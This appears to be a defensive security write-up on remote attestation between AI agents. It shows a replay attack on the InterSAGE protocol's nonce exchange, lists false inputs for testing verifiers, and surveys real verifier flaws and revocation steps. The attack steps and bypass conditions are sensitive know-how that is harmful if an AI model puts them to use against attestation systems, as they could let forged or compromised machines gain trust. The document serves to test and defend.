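*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of protocols to help agents from different organisations trust one another. A central registry signs each agent's identity card, which links the agent to its developer, code, operator and place of deployment. The paper presents a design and leaves detailed proofs and performance tests to later publications.

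InterSAGE uses the term "mutual attestation" for an exchange in which two agents prove that they hold the keys in their identity cards. The exchange doesn't require hardware evidence. Of the three options for protecting a key, the strongest is a TEE and the weakest is an ordinary file with restricted permissions. The registry checks the hash of an agent's code when it issues the card, so the card doesn't show what the agent is running now.

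After the two sides check each other's cards, the exchange works like this:

1. A's trusted software picks a random nonce n_A, signs it and sends both to B.
2. B's software checks the signature, picks its own nonce n_B, signs it and sends both to A.
3. A checks B's signature.
4. Both sides calculate a shared secret, k = H(n_A || A's signature || n_B || B's signature).

In the exchange Zou and colleagues describe, B signs only its own nonce, so nothing in B's reply depends on the nonce A has just sent. The exchange therefore doesn't support their claim that "replay is impossible because nonces are single-use and time-bounded".

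Suppose an attacker records B's reply to another client on Monday, with n_B = 83 and B's signature on 83. On Tuesday, A sends B a new challenge, and the attacker intercepts it and answers with Monday's reply. A checks B's signature on 83 and finds it valid. Keeping a list of nonces it has seen wouldn't help A, because it has never seen this one. A 60-second limit wouldn't help either, because A can't tell from a random number when B created it. An attacker can also replay A's first message to B, because that message contains nothing from B.

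Anyone who records the exchange can also calculate the shared secret k with a single hash, because both nonces and both signatures cross the network. In Tuesday's attack, the attacker would therefore have the same secret as A without having B's private key.

Other protections might limit the damage. Running the exchange over a properly authenticated TLS connection would keep an eavesdropper from recording it. The two sides also issue session tokens at the end, and the attack would fail if A required B to sign a token containing the new k. But the paper doesn't list this requirement as a step, and its threat model includes an attacker who can intercept, replay and insert messages anywhere on the network.

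In the well-known repair, each side signs both nonces, both identities and a new Diffie-Hellman value. The two sides derive k from the Diffie-Hellman secret, which never crosses the network. Monday's reply would then fail on Tuesday because it contains the wrong n_A. If B also put a hash of the signed values in the free field of its hardware report, A could check in the same exchange that B was running approved code.

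## Testing the verifier and withdrawing trust

InterSAGE's replay problem is visible in the published design. Other faults appear only in the code that checks evidence, where one missing comparison can let false evidence through even when the hardware is sound. A can look for these faults by sending its own verifier evidence that should be rejected. A can consider the deployment finished when an honest B gets its token, every false input below fails for the expected reason, and A's staff have practised cutting off a machine's access.

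### Eleven false inputs

| Test | False input | Check that should reject it | What the log should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed code | B with one edited character in its payment tool | Comparison with reference values | The tool's name, with the approved and received hashes |
| Reused nonce | Yesterday's genuine report | Nonce check | The nonce A sent and the one it received |
| Empty user field | A genuine report with nothing in the 64-byte field | Hash of the nonce, public key and permission | User field empty |
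| Other connection | A genuine report that B made for a second connection | Check that ties the evidence to the connection | Evidence from a different connection |
| Another key | B's real token, with a proof signed by a test key | The payment service's proof-of-possession check | Both keys' fingerprints |
| Debug mode | Approved B in a virtual machine whose memory the host can read through debugging | Verifier's policy | Debugging on |
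| Outdated firmware | Approved B on a server with old firmware | Minimum firmware version | The reported version and the minimum |
| Unlisted machine | Approved B on a genuine server that no trusted organisation has certified | Ownership check | The chip's ID and "no certificate" |
| Missing GPU report | Only the processor's evidence, for a job in which B runs its own model | Policy that requires both reports | GPU evidence missing |
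| Revoked machine | Approved B on a server that A withdrew a minute ago | Revocation list | The chip's ID and the time of withdrawal |
| Unreachable verifier | An honest B, while the verifier is unplugged | Issuer's rule for missing verdicts | "No verdict" instead of "failed", and the authority given |

A should start each test with a B that passes and change only one thing. If the server with old firmware also has an unapproved kernel, a rejection doesn't show whether the firmware check works. A should also check more than the verifier's log, because an issuer might ignore the verdict. The test succeeds only if B gets no token and no invoices or, in the test with another key, if the payment service refuses to pay.

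None of these inputs requires a forged signature. A can't easily obtain a stolen attestation key to test with, but the unlisted machine is a fair substitute because the ownership check should catch both.

A should run a second test of the nonce by collecting a few thousand from its verifier and confirming that none repeats. According to Vulners' *Keylime has a hardcoded attestation challenge nonce that allows replay attacks*, the open-source attestation program Keylime used a fixed nonce written into its code. Yesterday's report would then contain today's nonce and pass. A should also try to add the unlisted machine to the list without permission, because another Keylime flaw, described by compliancehub.wiki, let anyone with network access to its registration server register malicious machines as trusted.

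Nine of the tests depend on the kind of chip, so A should run those on both AMD and Intel, which makes 20 runs in all. A should also run the whole set again after every change to the verifier or its policy.

A's logs also need checking, since they should contain hashes and fingerprints but never private keys or complete tokens. Edgeless Systems' Contrast, which runs containers (packaged programs) inside confidential virtual machines, used to write a workload's secret to its logs by default, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Edgelesssys/Contrast package*.

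### Missing checks in published verifiers

On 16 August 2026, Cocos AI published two of the three most severe faults that Sardar and colleagues list for attested TLS. Both have a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. Edgeless Systems published the third on 24 August, with a score between 9 and 10.

One of the Cocos AI faults affected AMD machines. The software could accept evidence whose user field was empty or missing. A host could then present a genuine report alongside a key of its own. An easy way to make this mistake, though not necessarily how Cocos AI made it, is to compare the field only when there is something to compare:

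if the field is present and differs from the expected hash, reject

A missing field gets past this rule. The safe version is

if the field is missing or differs from the expected hash, reject

Evervault, a payment security company, had a similar gap in its library for the Go programming language. According to cve.yack.one, versions before 1.3.2 could accept incomplete attestation documents, mainly in applications that checked only one particular measurement.

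The other Cocos AI fault was in the Intel TDX code, which could match evidence to the wrong session. Sardar and Songbo Bu found both faults. A company that had tested only on Intel or only on AMD would have missed one of them.

The Edgeless fault was in the policies that Contrast generates to limit what a host can do to a virtual machine. These policies didn't detect every substituted container image, so the outside firm might have been able to swap B's program without attacking the chip. Markus Rudy found this fault, and Bu and Sardar found it independently.

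Sardar and colleagues don't record how the vendors fixed these three faults, but two related repairs are documented. Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis* explains that version 0.9.0 addresses the earlier relay flaw by tying evidence to the connection with a TLS exporter and sending it in exported authenticators. OSV's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026) describes an April fault in Contrast's generated policies that let a host overwrite files inside the virtual machine. Edgeless fixed it in version 1.19.1. Contrast writes these policies in advance, so after such an update A would probably also have to generate and approve new ones.

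A verifier can also check a signature without checking which program made it. On Intel machines, a program called the Quoting Enclave signs the evidence. *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening* (Phala, 2026) reports that Phala's verification library didn't require a check that the signing program was the authorised one, so a verifier could have accepted a report signed by a different program. A researcher reported the problem in January 2026, and Phala had made the check mandatory by February.

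Google's go-attestation library misread lists of the signatures that a computer's startup firmware uses to decide what it may load. Each list can begin with extra bytes from the manufacturer, and according to Corgea's *CVE-2026-12681*, the library read those bytes as entries in the list. A test would miss this error if its sample list had no extra bytes. The fix skips the extra bytes, checks their length and adds a test that includes some.

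Checking a version number against a database is a poor substitute for these tests. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) implies that later versions are safe, but Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that Contrast was still vulnerable. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) lists Privasys versions before 0.5.0 as affected by a flaw that let the client software accept reports that weren't tied to the TLS session. A should install the newer version and then run the "other connection" test on it.

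### When the verifier is unreachable

Suppose A's verifier goes offline for four hours. A delegates about 27 jobs a day, so the outage affects about 14 of them if they are spread evenly over an eight-hour working day. B's current token works for up to 10 more minutes. After that, A can refuse all work or allow some work with reduced authority.

| | Refuse all work | Allow reduced authority |
|---|---|---|
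| Payments and confidential invoices | They wait | They wait, unless the reduced level covers them |
| Documents that A could publish | They wait | B can process them without a token |
| What an attacker gains by disabling the verifier | A delay | A delay, plus any money or data that the reduced level allows |

If A let unchecked machines make 50-euro payments during the outage, a dishonest firm could take 700 euros from those 14 jobs, or 200 euros if the daily limit still applied. A should instead move every machine to the open tier, and its staff can pay urgent invoices by hand. If A has no public documents to delegate, refusing everything is simpler and stops no additional work.

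A's limit on reusing old verdicts should stay the same while the verifier is down. If A extended reuse from 5 minutes to an hour, the longest exposure with 10-minute tokens would rise from 15 minutes to 70. An intruder who had just broken into B could then disable the verifier to gain the extra time.

A verifier that is online may still lack current information. It gets certificates and lists of revoked keys from the chip makers' servers, and can keep copies in case those servers fail. Once a copy expires, the verifier should return no verdict. The verifier's source for this information also shouldn't be set by B's operator, who could point it to a server with an older list. Phala removed such a setting in the same update.

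Restoring the verifier gives an attacker another opportunity. GitLab's *GHSA-vqv5-385r-2hf8* (2025) describes a flaw in the recovery of Contrast's coordinator, the component that checks the other machines. An attacker could set up a false coordinator with a valid configuration but a secret seed they had chosen, then redirect traffic to it. By default, Contrast's command-line tool didn't compare the new coordinator's root certificate with the old one when a user set a new configuration. A should keep a copy of its verifier's public key somewhere else and check the verifier's key against it after any recovery.

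### After a chip flaw or a stolen key

Suppose researchers announce an attack on the processor in B's server. A should respond in this order:

1. Stop issuing tokens to every machine with the affected processor or firmware. A can do this with one change to the issuer's policy, before anyone knows whether an attacker has used the flaw.
2. Revoke the machine and its tokens. A adds the chip's ID to its revocation list and sends the numbers of B's unexpired tokens to the payment service and the invoice store. Both services must check these numbers at each request, or B's last token may work for another 10 minutes.
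3. Follow the chain. If B passed scans to agent C, A revokes C's token and any that C issued. A can't rely on B's earlier check of C either, because a compromised B could have accepted any machine.
4. Replace secrets, including any password that a key broker released to B and any certificate key on the machine. If A did this before step 2, the broker might send the new password to the same compromised machine.
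5. Update the reference values and the minimum firmware version.
6. Attest again, with a new nonce and a new key pair, and repeat the tests with the old version as an additional false input.

In step 5, A has to remove old measurements as well as add new ones. A Contrast flaw published on 6 December 2026 shows why. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-145606* (2026), Contrast's virtual machines automatically used certain unverified disk partitions at startup. A malicious host could add a partition containing its own files. It could also add swap space, which a computer uses when memory runs short, and then create a shortage so that the virtual machine wrote secrets to the disk unencrypted. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-145606* (2026) lists version 1.26.2 as the fix and records no known attacks. If A approved the new version but left an older one on its list, B's operator could keep running the older one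 and still pass attestation.

Sometimes the flaw becomes public before every machine has an update. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reported in December that the two companies' AI models had independently found a critical flaw in UEFI, the startup firmware of most modern computers. The flaw can bypass Secure Boot, which is supposed to allow only signed startup software. Firmware updates were still rolling out at the time of the report. A should move affected laptops from the proposals-only tier to the open tier until their owners can install an update.

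Revocation cannot recover invoices that B has already leaked, so A has to tell the suppliers concerned. A should also review the payments B made while the flaw existed, which may be a long period. Researchers reported the relay flaw in Cocos AI 167 days before the company published its advisory. If A had used that software and kept its logs for only 90 days, it would have lost the logs from the first 77 days of that period.

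### Waiting for the chip maker

A chip maker can revoke the certificate for a stolen attestation key, but only after someone reports the theft, and Sakurai warns that the maker may take time to act. Sakurai gives no typical delay, so the best available comparison is how long vendors take to publish warnings and fixes.

| Action | Documented time |
|---|---|
| Revoke a machine on one's own list, in Sakurai's prototype | Under 10 milliseconds |
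| Fix Phala's verifier | Reported in January 2026, fixed and published by February |
| Publish Cocos AI's relay flaw | 167 days after the first report, still without a patch |
| Give server makers AMD's platform firmware for Mior | At least 111 days after AMD's first listed fix |

The AMD figure assumes delivery on 1 December, the earliest date consistent with AMD's plan. Mior was public by 13 November, as The Hacker News reported, so attackers could read about it for at least 18 days before server makers had the platform firmware. Owners also need time to install it. During that period, A's own list would have been the quickest way to exclude affected machines.

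The delay with A's own list depends on how often the verifier downloads it. If the verifier downloads it every minute, a revoked machine could get one last 10-minute token and keep its authority for up to 11 minutes, unless A also revokes the token. Checking the list added less than a millisecond to verification in Sakurai's tests, so A has little reason to check it less often.

The list should identify machines by chip ID, because a chip gets a new attestation key with each firmware update. A list of approved machines is safer than a list of banned ones, because a banned Intel machine that gets a new ID after a factory reset might no longer match its entry. With a list of approved IDs, A would reject the machine because its new ID isn't listed.

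B's server can return to the full tier after a software flaw if it has the fix and passes the tests. If someone has stolen its attestation key, A should keep the server off the approved list until its organisation has issued new keys and revoked the old ones. AMD's Milan processors should stay off the list permanently.
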